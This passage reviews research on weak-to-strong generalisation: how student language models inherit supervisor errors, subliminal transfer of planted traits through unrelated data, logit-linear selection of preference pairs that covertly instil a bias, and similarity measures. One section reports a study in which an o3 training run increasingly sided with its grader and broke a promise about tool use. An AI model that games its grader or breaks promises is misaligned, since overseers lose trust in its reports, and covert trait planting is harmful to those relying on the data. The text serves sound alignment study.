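In 2023, Burns and colleagues began to measure how closely real language models copy their supervisors. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A small model that had learned a task from correct labels supervised a larger one, and a second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. The main score is the performance gap recovered:

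gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that the supervisor's errors did it no overall harm.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
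| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The preference task most resembles the padding example, and students did worst on it. But its "correct" labels are human choices, so a student that learned the raters' taste for long answers would score as correct. The task therefore measures only the errors that the small model added to the human ones.

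### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. They often agreed noticeably more often than the supervisor was correct. On a two-answer task, this can happen only if the two models share some errors. A student that was always right would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor exactly 70% of the time.

On the questions that the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did. This was surprising, because larger students have more capacity to fit wrong labels and Burns and colleagues did not stop their training early. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least from limited data. But larger models also make fewer mistakes of their own, so a larger student would share fewer errors with the supervisor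 even if it were trained on correct labels. The trend therefore combines a drop in inherited mistakes with a drop in mistakes that both models would make independently.

Changes in accuracy during training give clearer evidence that the student inherits mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. The supervisor's labels probably caused this decline, since a blind spot that the student already had would not make its accuracy fall. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

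Another remedy rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Both training methods started with the same supervisor and the same untrained student, so any overlap score measured before training would have given the same forecast for both, even though the results were very different.

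The experimenters also tested what students represented, as opposed to what they answered. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activity while the model itself stays unchanged. The average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks were:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fit a probe to the original model, using correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on the supervisor's labels, then fit a probe using correct labels | 78% |
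| Fine-tune the model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the student's representation. The 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the student's own answers after the same training. A student can thus give its supervisor's wrong answer while representing much of what it would need to give the right one. This is a problem for forecasts because an overlap score taken before training misses the change in the representation, and one taken afterwards may still not show which answers the student gives.

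### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested whether a student's tendency to inherit errors depends on how easily it can reproduce them. They ran a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and recorded its representation of each question. The supervisors were linear classifiers that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in that representation. Each student was a linear classifier that used all the numbers, so it could match its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 to train a student. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%, and the students hardly improved on them.

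The experimenters then produced labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the experimenters added random flips to labels from the 300-number supervisor, which was 80.3% accurate. The student reached roughly that supervisor's accuracy, so it removed the added noise but kept the systematic errors.

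This is good evidence for the second step of the chain, that sharing the relevant features makes a supervisor's error learnable. It also matches the projection theorem, in which a student that can express everything in the supervisor's labels learns all the supervisor's errors. This match is expected because both models are linear classifiers on a fixed representation, as the theorem assumes.

A further experiment fine-tuned whole models. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a small model's error rate, choosing which ones to flip in several ways:

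- at random
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

The gap recovered varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than the small model's natural errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how much harm its labels will do. Errors tied to an obvious feature such as length seem especially easy for students to learn, which is a concern when human raters prefer long answers.

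### Ranking supervisors by their representations

Xue and colleagues tested whether their label-free measure, the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch a pattern of labels, predicts a student's errors. In each experiment, they trained the same student separately on the labels of many supervisors and checked whether supervisors with a smaller factor produced students with fewer errors.

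| Task | Student | Supervisors | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties of molecules (3 datasets) | MolBERT, a transformer trained on molecules | 150 small transformers | A final linear layer |
| Ethics questions (2 datasets) | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 other embedding models | A final linear layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | The whole model |

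The 150 molecular supervisors came in three sizes and had between 1 and 50 rounds of pretraining. Charikar and colleagues had used a similar set-up to study misfit.

The factor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. The Qwen-7B result is the most interesting because fine-tuning a whole model changes its representation, which violates an assumption of the theorem. As a rough substitute, Xue and colleagues combined the activity of all the layers before fine-tuning, which worked better than using the last layer alone.

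Computing the factor also requires choosing how much of each representation to count and how strongly to regularise. For Qwen-7B, the reported result on each dataset is the best from a grid of 98 combinations of these choices. With only 28 supervisors, picking the best of 98 makes the result look stronger than it is. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the relationship.

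A more serious concern is that the factor may mostly measure how good the supervisor is. A supervisor with a richer representation will tend to have a smaller factor and give more accurate labels, which generally produce a better student. Xue and colleagues find that the factor predicts student performance better than the supervisor's size or the number of dimensions in its representation. For example, some small molecular supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because they had more pretraining. But the study reports no control for the supervisor's accuracy, the most important comparison here.

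In theory, equally accurate supervisors can produce students that perform differently, as in an example from Li and Cai. How often this matters for real models is unclear. The factor could still be useful to a developer who has no correct labels and so can't measure accuracy.

The design leaves two parts of the theory untested. Each experiment uses the same student throughout, so the results can't confirm that a student with more concepts may inherit more errors. The experiments also measure the student's total error, so a successful ranking of supervisors does not identify which specific mistakes the student will learn.

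### Predicting gains from shared mistakes

The replacement for error consistency that Goel and colleagues proposed is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

To get A, imagine that each model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives to the options. A is the chance that the two draws match, averaged over all questions. E is the match expected from two independent models that give the correct option the same average probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For questions with m options,

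E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty. Both get the same 60 right, and on the other 40 they choose different wrong options. Error consistency is 1, the maximum, because they are right and wrong on the same questions. But the observed agreement A is 0.60 and the agreement expected by chance E is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, so CAPA is 0.32. If they had chosen the same wrong options, CAPA would be 1.

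CAPA also accounts for near-ties. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their predictions are almost identical, but error consistency counts them as disagreeing. The drawback is that CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. For example, two identical models might give the right answer a probability of 70% on four-fifths of a set of two-option questions and 30% on the rest. They choose the same answer every time, yet their CAPA is only 0.11. If they made the same choices with complete certainty, their CAPA would be 1.

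Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity predicts the benefit of weak-to-strong training. They paired each of four supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with each of three students, with 7 to 9 billion. Each pair was trained on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, for a total of 180 runs, using the reward for confidence. They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student before training, then compared it with how much accuracy the student gained from training.

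Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this is because students that started further behind their supervisors had more to gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity accounts for 72% of the variation in gains before the control and about 12% of the remaining variation after it.

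The remaining correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 180 runs reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would. The student's confidence could also explain part of the correlation. A student that is unsure how to do a task before training will tend to have a low CAPA with any supervisor, and may gain a lot just from learning what the task is. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Showing that similarity causes smaller gains would require a way to make one model less similar to the other without making it less capable, which is an open problem.

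### How many mistakes the students inherited

The same study contains what may be the best available data on inherited mistakes, although it presents them as evidence about how knowledge transfers. Goel and colleagues also trained each student on correct labels, as a ceiling. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
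| Ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling got right | 89.2% |

They then split the test questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling were each right. Subtracting the averages in the table gives the approximate size of each group. The supervisor was wrong on 20.8% of all questions. Both were wrong on 10.8% of all questions, and only the supervisor was wrong on 10.0%.

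On those questions, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. The student and the supervisor both got the other 28.1% wrong, but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got them right. These errors nearly fit the definition of an inherited mistake, and they make up roughly 2.8% of all test questions, or about one in six of the student's errors.

Even this estimate may be too high. Two copies of a model trained on the same correct labels will usually differ on some questions because of randomness in training, so a second ceiling model would probably have missed some of these questions too. But these students were trained with the reward for confidence, which reduces copying, so ordinary training might have passed on more mistakes.

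The 10.8% of questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling got wrong may be shared blind spots, and they make up about half of the supervisor's errors. A high overlap in errors between a supervisor and its student may therefore consist largely of mistakes that the labels did not cause, so it is a poor guide to which mistakes the student inherited.

The supervisor's labels may also have passed on correct judgments. On the questions where only the ceiling was wrong, about 3% of the total, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The supervisor plausibly contributed to this, but Goel and colleagues go too far in saying that it can only come from knowledge the supervisor transferred, because another training run on correct labels would also get some of these questions right by chance. A developer who rejected a supervisor because of its errors could lose this benefit.

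### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Xue and colleagues find that a student does better when its supervisor can represent nearly everything the student can, while Goel and colleagues find that the student gains more when the two models differ. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measure success differently. In the first study, the student's error reflects how far it falls short of its ceiling, while the second measures how much the student improves from its starting point.

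For one student on one task, the starting point and the ceiling are fixed, so a larger gain always means a smaller shortfall from the ceiling, but across tasks the gain and the shortfall can increase together. Suppose a student goes from 60% to 80% on a task where its ceiling is 90%, and from 80% to 84% on another where its ceiling is 86%. The first task has both the larger gain, 20 points against 4, and the larger shortfall, 10 points against 2. Goel and colleagues pool 15 tasks, so their correlation can reflect such differences between tasks. The shortfall is more relevant for predicting inherited mistakes, because the gain also includes everything the student learned correctly.

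The studies also differ in what they count as a difference between models. If the supervisor can answer questions that the student currently gets wrong, the student has something to gain. If the student can represent something that the supervisor can't, the supervisor's labels may hold the student back. The projection measure covers only the second case. CAPA is symmetric, so both cases lower it.

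CAPA uses the answers that the student gives before training, whereas P_s describes what the student could learn. A student may do badly on an unfamiliar task and still represent everything it needs to learn it. Neither result shows that high or low overlap is safe. A combined test would have to measure representations, CAPA and the four-way split on the same models.

### Removing doubtful labels

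Several recent methods try to keep the student from inheriting its supervisor's mistakes by selecting which of the supervisor's labels to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) found that some of these labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the student could already answer, and used the student's own answers as labels for those questions. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks, and the classifier also worked on other tasks and levels of difficulty. The method offers less protection against mistakes the two models share, because a student that is confidently wrong would be training on its own mistake.

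*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns when to trust the supervisor and trains the student only on the trusted labels. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, the students came close to the accuracy they would have reached with correct labels, and sometimes exceeded it. This result supports the third step of the chain more directly than a correlation does. If changing only which labels are used removes most of the shortfall in accuracy, the discarded labels probably caused much of it.

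Filtering could hurt performance on hard problems if the trusted labels are mostly for easy ones. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. On hard puzzles, these models did about as well as models with no chess fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The chess results in *Trust Functions* suggest that a good filter can avoid this problem, at least when the supervisor gets enough of the harder puzzles right.

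Weak-to-strong training itself sometimes fails. In *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) study data in which some feature tends to accompany the right answer without making it right, as length often accompanies quality. They prove that a student may then fail to improve on its supervisor, and confirm this on several benchmarks. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident brought consistent gains. Human preference data contain many correlations of this kind, so successes on ordinary benchmarks may overstate how well weak-to-strong training works on preference data.

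### From model supervisors to human ones

Most tasks in these experiments were multiple-choice or similarly simple to mark. It may be unusually easy for a student language model to outperform a weak supervisor on such tasks, because it has already read text by people who knew the answers. Burns and colleagues addressed this by using image models that had never trained on labels as students. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Students can therefore improve on a supervisor without earlier exposure to human answers, though the stronger student recovered less of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, 42% compared with 58%.

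The greater worry is imitation saliency, meaning that human errors may be easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is trivial by including the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asking the student for its own. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks still showed real improvement.

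The students knew as much about the tasks as before, but the supervisor's answer was now easy to find. This is an extreme case, since no student can read a rater's answer directly from an ordinary prompt. But a student that predicts its raters well could fall somewhere between this result and the main ones. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having third-grade schoolchildren label the data. The children would make human errors, and adults could still supply the correct answers needed to train a ceiling model.

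## Experiments with deliberately planted errors and traits

Planting an error makes it easier to tell whether a student inherited a mistake or would have made it anyway. If a rule is so odd that no model would follow it on its own, such as accepting a sum only when its first digit is one too high, a student that follows it must have learned it in training. The experimenter also knows exactly which rule to look for inside the student. Burns and colleagues planted a simple error by flipping the labels on the longest prompts. Other experimenters have planted whole rules, tastes and loyalties.

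### Truth and error in the same model

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular systematic error when the name was Bob. They did this with eight language models on 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Four of the planted errors were:

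| Question | What decides Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Whether the second contains a negation word such as "not" |

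The experimenters then fitted linear probes to the models' internal activity on Alice's prompts. The truth and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts but differ on Bob's, so only Bob's prompts can show which of the two a probe tracks. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth, even though the model then gave Bob's wrong answer. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

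The hardest test fitted probes only to Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to Bob's prompts using correct labels, it distinguished true statements from false ones almost as well as on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867).

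A model can therefore learn a supervisor's error and keep nearly all of its knowledge of the truth. In these models, a single name in the prompt determines whether the model gives the erroneous answer or the correct one.

The design makes it easy for the model to retain the truth, because the model learned Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers in the same training run and needed both. A student trained only on Bob's labels would have less need to retain the truth, although the probes of Burns and colleagues suggest that it would still retain a good deal. The name also marks exactly when the model should err. Preference data rarely name the rater, so to predict a particular rater, a student would have to infer who was judging from subtler cues, as the human-simulator argument supposes.

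Mallen and colleagues report that the models had difficulty learning the wrong answers about capitals and about who wrote particular books. The difficulty with capitals may arise because a region's largest city is often its capital, so Bob's rule gives many correct answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Bob's labels are about the same subject as his errors. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass through data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, in which the supervisor is called the teacher:

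1. Tell a model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

When a model prompted to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the original model is trained on them, the copy often says "cat" when asked for its favorite animal. The original experiments found this effect with several of OpenAI's GPT models and, for some animals, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also occurs when the teacher model writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

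The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time. A student restricted to the smallest possible low-rank adapter (LoRA), an add-on that limits how the weights can change, did so 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also transmits the trait but needs far more data, contrary to Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the effect was an artefact of such adapters. As with the reward for confidence, an overlap score taken before training would have been the same for both students.

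Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared start matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher takes a small step Δ that strengthens a trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs. If training minimises squared error, that step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its component along the teacher's step has the sign of

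Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The theorem covers only one very small training step and gives the direction of the student's change, not its size. A toy experiment with handwritten digits tests longer training. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise digits and has three extra outputs that are left untrained. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to match those three outputs on random noise. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), such students recognised 54% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. *Sustained Gradient Alignment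 Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition. The steps were almost perpendicular to the digit-recognition direction, with an average cosine of 0.0075, so the trait builds up over many steps that each contribute very little.

Chauhan and Shah also moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages and found that CKA correlated with the student's accuracy at 0.98. This is weaker support for overlap as a forecast than it looks, because the distance between the starting weights drove both numbers. CKA was also not measured before training, so it could not serve as a forecast. Networks that started out identical scored 0.96, but would have scored exactly 1 before any training. The same CKA score can also accompany different amounts of transfer. Transfer fell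 to half at a CKA of about 0.85 in this experiment, but had already collapsed at 0.89 in another, where the teacher drifted away because it trained with larger steps.

### Common origin or shared concepts

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's trait, such as a preference for cats, did not pass to a student with a different base model through the numbers the teacher generated. Any two modern language models have the concept of a cat, so if shared concepts were enough, this student should pick up the preference about as strongly as a copy of the teacher would. Later work has found some transfer between different base models, and the size of the effect helps show how much shared concepts contribute.

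In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways. Some share the same initial random weights, some were trained on the same text in the same order, and some share neither. They trained students on numbers from a teacher with a planted preference for an animal, and control students on numbers from a teacher with no planted preference. They then counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

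| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

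All of these results are statistically significant, so transfer doesn't strictly require a common origin. But it is much weaker between different models, and the medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found much the same pattern for a skill, counting letters. Training a Qwen student on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised the student's accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

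*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that shared meaning is not the main channel for transfer. In its experiments, adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer substantially stronger, though it hardly changed the models' preferences. Random noise contains no concepts and only gives the two models more arbitrary quirks in common.

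Transfer between different models is easier when the data carry some meaning. In an experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that mentions the object of its preference. The preference can still reach other models, but Feng and colleagues report that human readers and AI judges can often spot subtle traces of it in the filtered text. Tang and colleagues found something similar when students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities. Students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage, but the list included probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one.

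The experiment closest to human feedback uses preference data that already exist. The method, logit-linear selection, searches a collection of choices for pairs that a biased model would find especially natural. For a prompt p, a chosen answer r⁺, a rejected answer r⁻ and a biasing instruction s, each pair gets the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

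where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If the model normally finds the chosen answer twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely when told to love owls, then w is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs takes on the bias, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that this works even when the student is a different model. Every choice in the selected data could be defensible, and the bias would come from which pairs are there. A human rater's leanings might tilt a dataset in a similar way, though much less sharply, because real datasets keep the other pairs too.

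When the training data is unrelated to the trait, a common origin matters far more than shared concepts. People share no origin with any language model, so the strongest form of subliminal learning can't happen with a human supervisor. Anything a student model picks up from a person probably has to depend on meaning that both can recognize, as in phantom transfer or logit-linear selection. Experiments in which the supervisor and student are built from the same base model may therefore overestimate what human labels would pass on.

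The results also count against using a single symmetric score. When models were trained on next-word probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. With number lists, Tang and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different points in its original training. They multiplied a number for how well the teacher transmits by a number for how readily the student learns, and corrected for how close together the two versions were. This explained 90–97% of the variation in held-out pairs. Transfer therefore depended mostly on the teacher and student individually rather than on the match between them.

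### Forecasting a trait before training

Blank and colleagues tried to predict what the data would transmit. They averaged a model's internal activity with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" and took the difference to get a direction in its representation space. They then added that direction to the activity of the untrained model, a technique called steering, and measured how much more often it named the animal. Across 16 animals, the size of this effect correlated with how strongly a Qwen student later acquired the preference (ρ = 0.75). Steering could not induce a preference at all for four of the animals, and preferences for those four did not transfer.

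The forecast may succeed simply because it reflects how strongly the teacher itself prefers the animal. In Pythia models, Tang and colleagues also found that steering predicted transfer, but they could no longer detect the relationship once they controlled for the teacher's preference. That preference isn't enough to predict transfer either. In their experiments with next-word probabilities, teachers that had learned to prefer bears from sentences at the start of documents were about as biased as those that had learned it from sentences at the end, but passed on much less of the bias.

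*Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), is the nearest working example of the forecast developers would want. It finds a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. Before fine-tuning, the method projects both the training answers and the model's own answers to the same questions onto that direction. The difference between them predicts how far training will shift the trait. The model's own answers are needed as a baseline because some questions draw flattering answers from almost any model, and training on answers like those the model already gives changes it little.

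The method needs only the student and the data, so it avoids having to represent a human rater's mind, but it does not measure overlap with the supervisor. To apply it to padding, a developer could find the direction in the student that separates long answers from short ones, then check whether the answers raters chose lie further along it than the ones they rejected. But the developer has to name the trait first, and an average over a whole dataset can miss an error confined to a small group of questions.

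Such forecasts also assume that the direction exists before fine-tuning and keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for several traits, finding that directions taken from early in a model's original training still steered the finished model. The precision of such forecasts is less certain. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used the original model to predict how steering one behaviour would change others. It predicted which behaviours would change more and in which direction, but not by how much. Knowing which behaviours are easy to shift in general was a better way to find the largest side effects.

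### Students that follow the grader

A student may also learn to give the grader what it wants, whatever that is. Like the human simulator, such a student looks well behaved as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by planting beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the first style, the measure is

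gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the alternative)

with the other party always wanting the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The study mostly reports the gap in log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable with others.

To check the method, experimenters trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership, then tested whether the measure could identify each model's loyalty. An earlier experiment, which planted a belief about only one party at a time, had failed. For example, after reading that European law favoured a certain style, a model trained to please the leadership inferred that the leadership favoured it too. When the experimenters planted opposing beliefs about the parties, the measure identified the right loyalty in most tests, although the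 model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader on average at later stages, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. In some versions of the documents, the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty, and in others these preferences were swapped.

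| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even without the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

Training seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to act on its predictions of what the grader rewards, and comparing concepts would not measure that tendency. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the later version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounts for the change. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, the increase was uneven across evaluations, and the grader was an automated program. A model may learn what a program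 rewards much more easily than what human raters reward, because human raters disagree with one another.

### From planted errors to human ones

Planted errors can prove that a route exists, and they can expose a faulty measurement, as they did for Højmark and colleagues. But they are a poor guide to how often human errors take the same route. Bob applies his rule every time, whereas a rater who likes long answers picks them only somewhat more often than short ones and has other preferences that favor different answers. Students probably learn consistent errors like Bob's more easily, as they did the errors that Burns and colleagues put on the longest prompts. Planted traits may also be shallower than natural ones. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their planted loyalties, which came from a fairly small amount of fine-tuning, are closer to surface patterns than to deep preferences.

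One of Bob's errors, the rule about negation words, does have a human origin. It comes from a known flaw in a dataset of sentence pairs, whose human writers tended to use words like "not" when asked for a contradiction. Mallen and colleagues turned this tendency into a rule without exceptions. A more realistic experiment would plant several documented human biases at the strengths measured in real raters, use the untrained student to predict which ones it will pick up, and then train it to check the predictions.

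## Tests of similarity measures against known answers

Similarity measures need to be checked against known answers, just as experimenters check a student against an error they planted. If a rater and a model score 0.8 on RSA over a set of answers, someone might conclude that the model has one of the rater's concepts, such as padding. That conclusion assumes that the score would have been lower if the model lacked that concept. Researchers have tested such assumptions by deleting information from networks, generating data from a model they chose, and comparing systems on material whose correct arrangement they already knew.

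### Early tests on altered networks

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay the same under changes that don't (specificity). To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted the directions along which its activity varied, starting with those where it varied least, while tracking how well a linear probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once the measured distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of another BERT trained from a different random start.

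| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA, an older measure based on correlated directions | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three but failed on specificity. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs that differed only in their random initialization than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA was the slowest to detect the damage because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variation.

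Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that CKA can also err in the opposite direction. They altered several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that the network's behaviour hardly changed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests how well the combined network performs.

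### Vowels and the choice of items

Khaous and Wisniewski changed the items instead of the network. They used vowels, which have a known arrangement. Each vowel has two main resonances, or formants, which reflect how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard signal processing can measure formants from a recording, so the distances between vowels do not depend on any of the models being compared. The study covered 15 languages with between 5 and 28 vowel categories. For each of 27 representations, they averaged the activity over all instances of each vowel and used RSA to compare these averages with the formant arrangement.

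| Source of the representation | Median RSA score |
|---|---|
| The formant arrangement itself, as a check | 1.00 |
| 8 trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| 3 standard descriptions of sound by frequency, with no learning | 0.85 |
| 4 neural networks that compress audio | 0.84 |
| 9 networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound | 0.33 |

Networks that have learned nothing score 0.50, and a fixed formula that breaks sound into frequencies scores 0.85. The formula scores well because the differences between vowels are already present in the sound, and few people would say it has the concept of a vowel. Similarly, a program that counts words would match a rater who sorts answers by length, even with no concept of padding. A system can therefore score high merely by passing on a property of the input.

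The main experiment used English, which has 28 vowel categories in this data, and measured the gap in score between HuBERT, a trained speech model, and one of the frequency descriptions. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes. The average gap changed by only 0.005 between sets of 5 vowels and the full set of 28, but the gap for a single set depended heavily on which vowels it contained. Two analysts who each drew five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the effect they were trying to measure was 0.0545. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the frequency description would score higher than HuBERT on about 35% of the five-vowel sets.

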